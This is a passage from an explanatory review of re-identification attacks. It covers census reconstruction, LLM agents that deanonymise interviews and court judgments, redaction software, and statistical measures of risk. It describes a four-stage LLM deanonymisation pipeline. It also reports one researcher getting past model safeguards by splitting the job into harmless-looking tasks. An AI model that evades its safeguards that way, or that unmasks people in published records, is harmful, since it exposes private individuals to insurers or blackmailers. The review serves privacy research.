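Suppose an agency publishes tables about a block where three people live. Their median age is 36 and their mean age is 27. The median is the middle age, so one resident is 36. The three ages add up to 81, so the other two residents' ages add up to 45, and the older of those two must be at least 36. Only ten sets of ages fit, from 0, 36 and 45 to 9, 36 and 36.

There are 78 ways to assign sexes to these ten sets. Each further figure the agency publishes rules some of them out.

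| Published figure | Combinations of ages and sexes that still fit |
|---|---|
| Three residents | 1,353,400 |
| Median age 36 | 18,742 |
| Mean age 27 | 78 |
| Two females, one male | 29 |
| One resident under 18, a girl | 19 |
| One resident aged 5–9, one 35–39, one 40–44 | 2 |
| The man is in the 40–44 group | 1 |

The residents are a girl of 5, a woman of 36 and a man of 40. The man needs only the first three figures to find the other two ages. He subtracts his own age from 81, which leaves 41. The median is 36, so one of the others is 36 and the other is 5.

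The rebuilt records have no names, but anyone who knows the family can supply them. If the agency also publishes race or marital status by age group, the same method adds those details to each record.

### Too many answers that are too accurate

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general result of this kind in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003): an agency that gives too many answers that are too accurate allows others to rebuild its records. Suppose a database shows whether each of n people has a certain illness. An attacker may ask how many people in any group S are ill, and the agency's answer a(S) is off by at most E. Write x(S) for the true number and y for any list of ill people that fits the answers equally well. Then:

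Suppose a statistical agency publishes, for every possible group of people in a dataset, a count of those with some yes/no attribute, and each count is within E of the true one. If a reconstructed dataset's counts are also all within E of the published ones, it gives the wrong attribute for at most 4E people.

The proof starts with the people whom y wrongly lists as ill. The true number of ill people in this group is zero, while the number according to y is the size of the group. Both numbers are within E of the agency's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the people whom y wrongly lists as healthy, so y is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 10,000 people and answers that are off by at most 10, the attacker is right about at least 9,960 of them.

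No agency publishes counts for every possible group. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that counts for about n(log n)² random groups are enough to rebuild nearly all of n people's records, provided the errors are much smaller than √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen in each count would give little protection.

Someone attacking census tables has to work with the groups the agency chose. According to *Anonymization*, a review of the field, the only documented successful reconstruction attack on real published statistics is the US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables.

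### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people in the 2010 census. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, reported in *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem* (2018) that the records could be rebuilt quite accurately, but that the risk of re-identification was small. In his *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), written for a court case, he estimated that at least 52 million people were exposed, and potentially 179 million. The Bureau relied on the reconstruction when it chose to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published figures can reveal about any one person. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the random noise that differential privacy requires, as Johnson and Bowen report in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy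 Analysis*.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. It uses 34 tables, of which 18 cover census blocks, the smallest areas in the census, and 16 cover tracts, which typically have between 1,200 and 8,000 residents. The block tables count people by sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and age, with most adults in five-year bands. The tract tables give ages in single years.

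The researchers turned the published figures into equations whose unknowns are the numbers of residents with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity. A program then searched for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. The block tables alone determine the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, so the program mainly had to work out race, ethnicity and the exact ages of adults.

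The researchers also calculated how far any two solutions for the same block could differ. When ages were grouped into bands, 70 percent of blocks had only one possible solution. These mostly small blocks were home to 97 million people, about 22 per block. An outsider could have established all this from the published tables alone.

The 97 million rebuilt records exactly match records in the file the Bureau used to make its tables, but that file differs somewhat from people's answers. To protect respondents, the Bureau had swapped some households with similar ones nearby, most often households on small blocks or with a member whose race was unique there. Nationwide, 91.9 percent of the rebuilt records match a real response on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, and 46.6 percent do when the exact age must also match.

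On blocks with fewer than ten residents, 74 percent of the reconstructed records match a response when ages are grouped into bands. The Bureau's swapped file matches the responses on these blocks at the same rate. Swapping therefore gave these residents some protection, but publishing tables instead of the file added almost none beyond hiding exact ages.

### Adding names to the rebuilt records

To put names to the reconstructed records, the researchers used commercial data that the Bureau had bought around 2010, which gave people's names, addresses, sex and age but not their race or ethnicity. For each person in the commercial data, they looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and took the race and ethnicity from that record. They counted a match as confirmed if the person's census response showed the same race and ethnicity. They then repeated the process with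 names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with very accurate data.

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota, reports the Bureau's first results using commercial data. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports the Bureau's results using census-quality data.

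| | First figures | Abowd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records that agree with a response, exact age | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| Matches with commercial data | 139 million (45%) | 166 million (57.9%) |
| Confirmed matches | 52 million (16.9%) | 68 million (23.9%) |
| Matches with census-quality data | 238 million (77%) | 268 million (97.0%) |
| Confirmed matches | 179 million (58%) | 209 million (75.5%) |

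The records were rebuilt about equally well in both rounds, but the number of matches rose, partly because Abowd and colleagues matched on exact age first and then on age band, which finds people whom exact age misses. They also left people whose records had too little information to identify them out of the percentages. That explains only a small part of the increase, because 68 million matches would still be 22 percent of the whole population. They also used two more tables, which raised the share of blocks with a single solution from 65 to 70 percent.

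Most matches with the commercial data were wrong, mainly because that data was poor. It placed only 106 million of 287 million people on the block where the census had counted them. Even if the Bureau had published everyone's true responses, with ages in bands, only 49 percent of the matches would have been right, compared with 41 percent for the rebuilt records.

### The objection that guessing does as well

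Ruggles and Van Riper object that the Bureau did not compare its results with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks, drawing the residents' ages and sexes at random from the national population. They then drew 10,000 more combinations of age and sex, looked for each one on every block, and found a match 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block would be right for 77.8 percent of people, so they expected 40.9 percent of random guesses to match a resident on age, sex, race and ethnicity. The Bureau had reported a match rate of 46.5 percent.

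The simulation probably overstates the accuracy of random guessing, because it counts two guesses that fit the same resident as two matches, whereas a reconstructed block has to account for each resident once. Guessing also does badly on small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstructed records got age, sex, race and ethnicity right just over 20 percent of the time.

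Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20 percent to the five-year age groups in the block tables, since a guess within a group is right about one time in five. They add that anyone can rearrange the tables into an almost perfectly accurate list of residents, giving each person's sex, race, ethnicity and age group. This concedes the Bureau's main point about reconstruction. The 46.5 percent is low because exact ages are hard to recover. An attacker who already knows people's ages often doesn't need the reconstruction to give exact ages, because an age group is enough to tell most residents of a small block apart.

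They also cite a Bureau test in which swapping half of all households lowered the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent, which they think shows that most matches are due to chance. A later test by Abowd and colleagues is evidence against this. When they raised the share of swapped households from 5 to 50 percent, agreement with the responses fell from 91 to 63 percent with ages in bands and from 47 to 33 percent with exact ages, which is more than chance matches would have fallen.

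In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities, and that the Bureau's 179 million comes from only one of them. This is a fair criticism of the first figures, but it does not apply to the 70 percent of blocks where Abowd and colleagues later showed that only one solution exists when ages are grouped into bands.

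Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicts everyone's race and ethnicity from the majority on their block. He argues that census data is supposed to allow this kind of inference, so making it is not an attack.

### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing works about as well as using the reconstructed records for the population as a whole. With commercial data, always guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is right for 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstructed records. The Bureau replies that the two methods are right for different people.

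Suppose that nine of a block's ten residents are white and the tenth, a woman of 37, is Asian. Guessing "white" for everyone would be right about the other nine and wrong about her. The rebuilt records include an Asian woman aged 35 to 39, and if no other woman on the block is in that age band, anyone who knows her age and address can tell that the record is hers and learn her race. If she had not answered the census, the tables would contain no such record. Because the discovery depends on her own answer, Abowd and colleagues count it as a breach of confidentiality.

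To measure this, Abowd and colleagues selected the 3.4 million people who lived on a block with only one solution, were the only resident there of their sex and age band, and did not have the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The table shows how often each method was right when the attacker had census-quality names and ages.

| Method | Everyone | The 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
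| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

This is strong evidence that the tables exposed people whom guessing could not have exposed. An attacker can also tell from the tables which blocks have one solution and which residents are unique. This answers the objection by Ruggles and Van Riper that an intruder could not know which conclusions are true. Ruggles thinks an investigator would give up after realising that most of the rebuilt data was wrong, but the investigator can ignore the unreliable blocks.

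The 95 percent is a share of the matches, however, and the attack matched only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people, mostly because swapping had moved the others or changed who appeared on their blocks. The attack was correct for 2.3 million people, or 68 percent of the group.

The second uses the commercial data. With it, the attack was right about 560,000 people in the group, again about 95 percent of those it matched. This counts only people whom the commercial data placed on the right block. A real attacker in 2010 would have been wrong more often, because they would also have matched people who lived elsewhere and could not have reliably told which matches those were. Abowd and colleagues say that commercial data had become much more accurate by 2020.

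The group is also deliberately narrow. Across all blocks with fewer than 100 residents, about 24 million people were not of their block's most common race and ethnicity, and the rebuilt records were correct for more than half of those they matched. Guessing race and ethnicity in proportion to the block's population was at least 32 percentage points less accurate.

### Ranking rebuilt records by confidence

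When several sets of records fit the published statistics, an attacker needs another way to decide which records to trust. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, start with a random set of records and have a program adjust it until its totals come close to the published ones. They repeat this 100 times and rank the records by how often they appear in the results, on the assumption that a record that appears often is probably real.

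The true census responses are confidential, so the researchers tested the method on artificial records that the Bureau had designed to resemble them. In one randomly chosen tract from each state, more than 90 percent of the reconstructed records in the top half of the ranking matched records in the test data, ignoring which block they were in. Guesses based on the national, state or county population did worse. A guess based on half of the tract's own records did better than the method, but the method overtook it when the researchers started the program from those same records. They ran everything on an ordinary desktop computer.

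The ranking does not give the probability that a given record is real, and Dick and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could not calculate this without the true data. They also did not try to put names to the records. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which the ranking did not help to re-identify people or learn their characteristics. A likely reason is that many high-ranking records describe common kinds of people. A record of a white woman of 45 in a mostly white tract will almost certainly match somebody, but it reveals little about anyone. The ranking therefore adds less to the Bureau's case than the blocks with a single solution do.

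### What remains in dispute

The critics have shown that guessing gives numbers similar to the Bureau's national totals, including the 52 million and 179 million people it described in court, so those totals are weak evidence of how much the tables revealed. The Bureau has shown that its block tables were nearly equivalent to a list of residents, and that such a list reveals far more than guessing does about people unlike their neighbours. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would bother to use the list.

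*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, reports no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from the decennial census. Ruggles and Van Riper write that the census asks for little that voter lists and property records don't already show. The lack of known cases is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the tables are safe, since someone who used them to identify people would have no reason to announce it. Abowd and colleagues report that demographers and the consultants who help redraw electoral districts already convert census tables into individual records to improve their own databases. Commercial databases often lack information about children, whom the census covers.

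The experiment dealt only with race and ethnicity and used about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics. Other 2010 tables describe households, including same-sex couples, adopted children and older people living alone. Abowd and colleagues expect that an attack on those tables would reveal facts much harder to guess from a person's neighbours, but they did not carry one out.

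## Identifying people in free text with language models

Court judgments, inquiry reports and hospital letters have no columns that an attacker could match against a voter list. To identify someone in a redacted judgment, an attacker has to read it, notice the telling details, look them up and compare the results with the text. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), skilled investigators reserved this work for high-value targets, and everyone else was safe because nobody would spend hours on them.

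This protection was weak even before language models could help. For *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) gave 54 law students 50 published German judgments and up to 35 minutes per attempt. The students had no training in re-identification, used free websites and were paid roughly the minimum wage, so an attempt cost about €7. They gave confident answers for 184 of the 484 redacted details in the judgments, such as names, towns and web addresses. Several students worked on each judgment, so there were 379 confident answers in all. The researchers could check 294 of these and confirmed 262, but only about a quarter of the confirmed answers were names of individuals.

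The researchers chose the judgments to cover every common redaction method, so the results don't show what share of German judgments is vulnerable. Initials were an especially weak form of redaction, because a court's district may have only one town beginning with B. More than half of the confirmations relied on a detail the court had left in that could fit only one person or place, such as an athlete's fifth-place finish at a particular tournament. Sometimes the court redacted a name in one paragraph but missed it in another.

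### How the attack works

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do all of this reading and comparing. Lermen and colleagues divide the attack into four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads what an anonymous person has written and lists the facts that could help identify them, such as their job, home town and hobbies.
2. **Search.** The program converts each list into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing numbers is cheap, so it can quickly pick the 100 most similar candidates out of tens of thousands.
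3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the best match, and a stronger model checks that pair for contradictions.
4. **Calibrate.** The model gives a confidence score, and the program names someone only if the score is high enough.

In the last stage, an attacker can trade recall for precision by setting a stricter threshold, which produces fewer but more reliable names. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attack names correctly, and precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct.

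A skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Lermen and colleagues think that language models matter mainly because they make the search cheap.

### Results on online posts

To test the attack on people whose identities they already knew, the researchers found users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000.

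| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Recall at 90 percent precision reached 68 percent with 1,000 candidates instead of 89,000. The older method adapts an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares people on a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and ignores everything else they write.

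People who reveal more are easier to find, as with medical bills and tram trips. In a test on Reddit film discussions, recall at 90 percent precision was 3 percent for users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48 percent for those who had mentioned at least ten.

The researchers also tested an agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search and decide its own next step. They gave it descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to find each person on the open web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

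All these figures concern online posts, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may be too high for people who want to stay anonymous. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile probably isn't trying hard to hide their identity.

Most of the tests also guarantee that the person sought is among the candidates. If only a fraction π of the people sought can be found at all, then:

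Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

T is the share of findable people whom the attack names correctly, M is the share of findable people whom it names wrongly, and F is the share of people who cannot be found to whom it still assigns a name. Suppose T is 50 percent, M is 5 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone can be found, 91 percent of the names are right. That falls to 78 percent if one person in ten can be found, and to 32 percent if one in a hundred can. This matters for court and hospital records because many patients and litigants have little about them online.

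An attacker can compensate by naming someone only when very sure. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 can be found, the attack would name 9 percent of those people at 90 percent precision. But that would require it to give a false name to no more than about one in a million of the people who can't be found, and the test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to support the estimate.

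### Results on published interviews

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, about how people use AI at work. These interviews are closer to government text because they are open data that Anthropic had redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, using widely available tools and a few plain-language instructions. Li got around the models' safeguards by dividing the job into tasks that looked harmless.

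Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, out of 125 in a dataset of interviews. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be right. They had no list of the interviewees to check against, so they relied on their own comparison of the interviews with public profiles.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The true rate may be higher, since they could count only matches they verified. To measure success properly, they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. Their best agents named 47 to 48 percent of these people, but that rate applies to people chosen because they have a public presence.

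The names that the agents marked as high-confidence were much more likely to be right. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, precision was between 18 and 45 percent for all suggested names and between 89 and 97 percent for the high-confidence ones. Two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download, so a company that monitors its own chatbot for misuse would not catch attacks that use them.

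### What cheap attempts mean for large collections

The price difference between a student and an agent is modest for one judgment but large for a whole archive. Deuber and colleagues found about 35,000 civil and criminal judgments from 2016 to 2020 on the websites of the German states. At 33 minutes each, students would need more than 19,000 hours to attempt each one once, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If an agent costs as much per judgment as it does per online profile, the archive would cost between $35,000 and $140,000, and many agents could work at once.

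An attacker also no longer needs to choose a target beforehand, because an agent can try to identify everyone in an archive and report only high-confidence matches. Identifying a few percent of the people in a large archive might be enough for an insurer or a blackmailer.

### Court judgments

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could name the people in 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court, which knows the real names, checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on Swiss legal texts or news each identified the same one person. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was tested on only 50 of the rulings and gave refusals instead of names.

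The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand, usually by combining several news articles that each revealed a different detail. They gave GPT-4 a search tool and about 1,700 articles, including the relevant ones, and it identified the person in five of the seven rulings. They concluded that the risk was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. That was reasonable for models without web access, but the second experiment suggests that the models mainly lacked the right articles, which an agent can now search for.

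Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, reached a similar result with 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their model used a collection of documents to try to restore each masked detail. When the collection contained legal reports, summaries and invented news articles about the cases, the model restored 15 percent of the details exactly, but only about 7 percent of direct identifiers such as names. When the collection included the original judgments, it restored 57 percent of the details and 82 percent of the direct identifiers. The model was small, and restoring a date or a place does not necessarily identify anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people a current agent would find.

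None of these experiments tested a current agent with web search on real anonymised judgments. The evidence that judgments are vulnerable to agents is therefore indirect and comes from the students, who succeeded with ordinary web searches, and from the agents' results on interviews. People in newsworthy cases are probably at most risk. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that, within about ten years, Swiss authorities registered at least 18 name-change requests that followed the re-identification of convicts.

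### Names that the redaction missed

A redacted document can identify someone because a name is still in it or because the rest of the text points to one person, and better software for detecting names solves only the first problem.

Detection has become very good. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors, including several language models, and replaced everything any of them flagged as identifying, apart from dates. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. The researchers then attacked the result by comparing how often each invented name appeared with how common real names are, which identified nobody. They also tried to recognise patients by the words surrounding their names, and did no better than chance.

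Maier and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the software finds names, but weaker evidence that the patients are anonymous. The letters came from a collection that was already de-identified, so the researchers had inserted the names themselves. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so the word-matching attack had no second letter to compare. Even with the names left in place, it succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures reflect the letters more than the protection. They also didn't test an agent that searches the web for more information about a patient.

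Their results on e-mails from the energy company Enron are more informative, because the same people appear in many messages. Replacing names cut the word-matching attack's success rate from 72 percent to 0.9 percent, or to 3.9 percent when the attacker could train on examples. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack succeeded five times as often. In a plain-language account, Maier (2026) concludes that publishers should focus on finding every identifier rather than on cleverer replacements.

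Finding every identifier also damages the rest of the text. The 13 detectors altered 13 percent of the ordinary words in the hospital letters and 38 percent in the e-mails.

Small error rates also add up over a long document. heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans* reports that a specialised model found about 99 percent of direct identifiers in German district court judgments on rental and traffic law. At that rate, a judgment with 50 direct identifiers has a 40 percent chance of keeping at least one, if the misses are independent. Maier and colleagues did better on 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but still left a name in 47 of them.

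A single anonymisation mistake can be hard to undo once others have copied the document. *Anonymization error*, from heise online, describes a German judgment that a court had failed to anonymise properly. The free database Openjur republished it, and the person concerned sued the database. The Hamburg Regional Court decided that third parties are not liable for such mistakes, at least when they publish for journalistic purposes.

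### Identity in the remaining text

Language models can infer personal details from hospital notes even after identifiers are removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed identifiers from 222,949 American hospital notes with standard software, then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or visit, including sex, borough and type of insurance. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 78 for borough, compared with 83 when the identifiers were still in the notes, so removing them did little to hide where patients lived.

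The researchers then used the predictions to narrow down a list of patients and picked one at random from those who fitted. At best, this found the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, compared with 0.0091 percent when they guessed the most common value for each fact. The attack assumes that someone already has the hospital's full patient list, which few outsiders have. But it also ignores most of what the notes say about a patient's life and illness, which an agent could search for. Morris (2024), in *DIRI*, reports that a language model matched 9 percent of notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to the right patient, even after the best of three tools had masked the identifiers.

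None of these clinical studies used government-published records. They show that medical text can still point to a patient after redaction, but they do not measure how often a stranger could name the patient in a published note.

The same problem is clearer in the interviews because the agents could search the web. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of artificial interviews that agents had previously identified. At least one agent still identified 85 percent of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, though some agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

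Language models can also rewrite the passages that reveal a person's identity. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of people whom AI agents identified while keeping 72 to 76 percent of the useful content. Courts have less freedom to do this, because the identifying detail may be the reason for the decision. Deuber and colleagues give the example of a malpractice case that depends on whether the doctor was a specialist in a particular field.

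## How often re-identification succeeds

Researchers have identified people in every kind of release described so far. The share of people at risk in a release is harder to estimate, because most researchers looked for a few targets, often public figures or themselves, and stopped once they had made their point. The estimate also depends on how one measures risk.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose a health agency publishes 10,000 records, one per patient, and an attacker knows everyone's age band, sex and region. In the file, 9,950 patients each share all three values with 49 others, and the remaining 50 each have a unique combination.

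The risk to a known target is the chance that an attacker who knows a person is in the file will pick that person's record. If k records match what the attacker knows and the attacker has to guess, the chance is 1/k, which is 2 percent for 9,950 of these patients and 100 percent for the other 50. The risk to the most exposed person is the highest such chance in the file, here 100 percent. The average risk across the file is (9,950 × 0.02 + 50 × 1) / 10,000, or about 2.5 percent.

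The agency could therefore truthfully report an average risk of 2.5 percent for a file that leaves 50 patients with no protection. The average helps estimate how many people a company could identify if it tried everyone, but it understates the risk to a patient with an unusual combination of characteristics.

Re-identification tests often measure the average risk across a dataset. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes one such test on medical claims that a US health care network released for a data science contest. A program simulated 10,000 attacks on randomly chosen patients and calculated how often they succeeded. On the invented file above, a test like this would give a success rate of about 2.5 percent, which would not reveal the 50 exposed patients.

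### Unique in a sample, unique in the population

Many files cover only a sample of the population, and someone who is unique in the sample may match other people outside it. In 2015 de Montjoye and colleagues reported that four purchases singled out 90 percent of 1.1 million credit card customers. In response, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a simulation with an invented population of 22 million, of which 1.1 million is a 5 percent sample. In the simulation, 90 percent of the sample could be unique even when less than 1 percent of the population was.

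As a simpler example, suppose that exactly three people in the population share each combination of purchases, so nobody is unique. Someone in the sample will still look unique if neither of the other two is in it. Each has a 95 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that both are is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent.

De Montjoye and Pentland (2021) objected, in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, that the artificial dataset other critics had anonymised bears no resemblance to modern datasets with many facts per person. The IAPP's invented population has the same weakness, so it can't show how many real customers are unique, and neither can the 90 percent figure.

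Sampling protects people less than the example may suggest. An attacker who finds a single match will be right one time in three without knowing whether the target is in the sample, and every time if they know the target is in it, because the only record that fits must be the target's.

### The 99.98 percent estimate

Attackers usually have only the sample, so they need a way to judge whether a match is unique in the population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed how to do this in four steps:

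1. Use the sample to estimate how common each value is, such as each age or each number of children.
2. Estimate how strongly each pair of columns is related, and combine the results in a statistical model. The model gives p, the probability that a random person has exactly the target's combination of values.
3. Calculate the chance that nobody else in a population of n people has that combination. This is (1 − p)^(n−1), the earlier uniqueness formula with p in place of 1/N.
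4. Calculate the chance that a match is correct, which is (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np). This is higher than the chance of being unique, because an attacker who has to choose between two people is still right half the time.

For Governor Weld, the method gives a 58 percent chance that his combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique, and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney's match was correct. The 77 percent is higher than the two-thirds that Barth-Jones allowed, even though it does not account for the voters whom Sweeney's list had ruled out. If the insurance data had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 percent.

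Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 datasets for which they knew which people were unique. They built these from US census records, three surveys and a leaked register of Turkish citizens in which they had replaced the values with meaningless numbers. When the model was given data on only 1 percent of the people, its estimate of the share who were unique was off by about 4 percentage points on average. Of the records that the model estimated were more than 95 percent likely to be unique, about 7 percent were not.

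Rocher and colleagues estimated that 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts would be unique on 15 demographic attributes, using a model built from a 5 percent census sample. The result is best known in the broader form given in the paper's abstract, that 15 of these attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. Rocher and colleagues did not identify anyone this way, and an attacker would need to know all 15 facts about a target, in the form in which the file records them.

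The figure of 99.98 percent is also more precise than the tests support. At most 96 percent of people were unique in any test dataset, and the typical error was much larger than the gap between 99.98 and 100 percent. Still, ZIP code, birth date and sex already single out most Americans, so twelve more facts would plausibly single out nearly everyone.

Rocher and colleagues argue that an attacker can calculate how likely a match in an incomplete dataset is to be right, and act only on those likely to be right. Their tests support this, even when few people in the population are unique. They wrote the paper partly to answer sceptics who argue that any such match could be a stranger, so everyone in the dataset can plausibly deny being there.

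Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology in London, made a different criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019). He pointed out that almost all the paper's examples include exact birth dates and postcodes, which British medical databases do not give to researchers, and that only approved researchers can use those databases. This is a good reason not to apply the 99.98 percent figure to those databases. His criticism applies less to open data, which anyone can download, although some open files also leave out birth dates and full postcodes.

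### How success falls as the number of candidates grows

A person is easier to identify among a hundred people than among a million. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a formula that predicts success in a large population from tests on small ones. They measure success as the average across the records in the file.

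The formula has two parameters. Entropy, measured in bits, describes how finely the attacker's information divides people into groups. Tail complexity describes how many people have rare combinations of characteristics. Given an attack's success rate at two or more population sizes, a program fits both parameters and estimates the rate at any other size. For example, an attack that succeeds 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000 should succeed about 21 percent of the time among 10,000.

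Modelling how common each combination of attributes is improves on the popular rule that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth. That rule rests on 2^33 being about 8.6 billion, and it assumes that all combinations are equally common. With 40 bits, the predicted success rate for the world's population ranges from 45 to 99 percent, depending on the tail of the distribution.

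Rocher and colleagues checked the formula on 476 sets of results. These covered attacks that match people on fixed facts such as demographics, on a few points from a long history, or, using machine learning, on approximate information such as faces or writing. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Population compared with the test | Fixed facts | Points from a history | Approximate information |
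|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 times larger | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 times larger | 29 | 33 | 23 |

The formula is therefore useful for moderate increases in population size but poor for very large ones. Rocher and colleagues estimate that a face recognition system could use one photograph to pick the right person out of 7.53 billion 62 percent of the time. This estimate is very rough because the population is more than 7,000 times larger than the million faces in the largest test behind it.

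They also predict that methods based on writing style will lose accuracy quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The language model attack by Lermen and colleagues lost accuracy much more slowly as the number of candidates grew, probably because it relied on facts people mentioned about themselves.

When many people have rare combinations of attributes, the number who are unique keeps rising as the population grows, even as their share and the average success rate of re-identification fall. Rocher and colleagues warn that some people are still identifiable when the average success rate is 5 percent, and that a low rate for one attack doesn't show that the data is safe from others.

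### Attacks on data that met a standard

The best-known evidence for the sceptical side is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified someone, six of them on health data. The attacks identified an average of 26 percent of the records, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 48 percent.

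Only two of the 14 re-identification attacks used data that met an existing standard. In one, researchers matched a sample of British census records to a household survey and confirmed eight matches. The US health department commissioned the other, which used records without the 18 kinds of detail listed in US health privacy rules, such as full dates and most digits of the ZIP code. It identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013 percent.

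El Emam and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence is insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. The 26 percent average combines very different attacks. Sweeney's identification of Weld counts as 1 success in 135,000, although she was looking only for him. An expert witness's identifications from type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis count as 18 of 20. If researchers stop after one success, the rate depends more on when they stopped than on how easily people in the data can be re-identified.

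The 0.013 percent rate is a better measure, because the researchers tried to identify as many people as they could, but it comes from one attack on one dataset. At that rate, an attack on a file as large as Washington State's hospital data would re-identify about 86 records. The attack also took place before language models could search the web for more details.

Everyone who wrote the review consulted on de-identification for governments and companies. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the field. These ties don't affect the count of attacks, which others can check.

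Later reviews have not replaced the 2011 figures. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relies on them, and adds that the academic literature describes no new attacks in settings where approved researchers work under strict controls and cannot link in other data. This finding supports restricting access, but it is little evidence about the risk from open files. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* searched the literature up to November 2024, but its aim was to list risk factors.

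### Tests by the UK's statistical office

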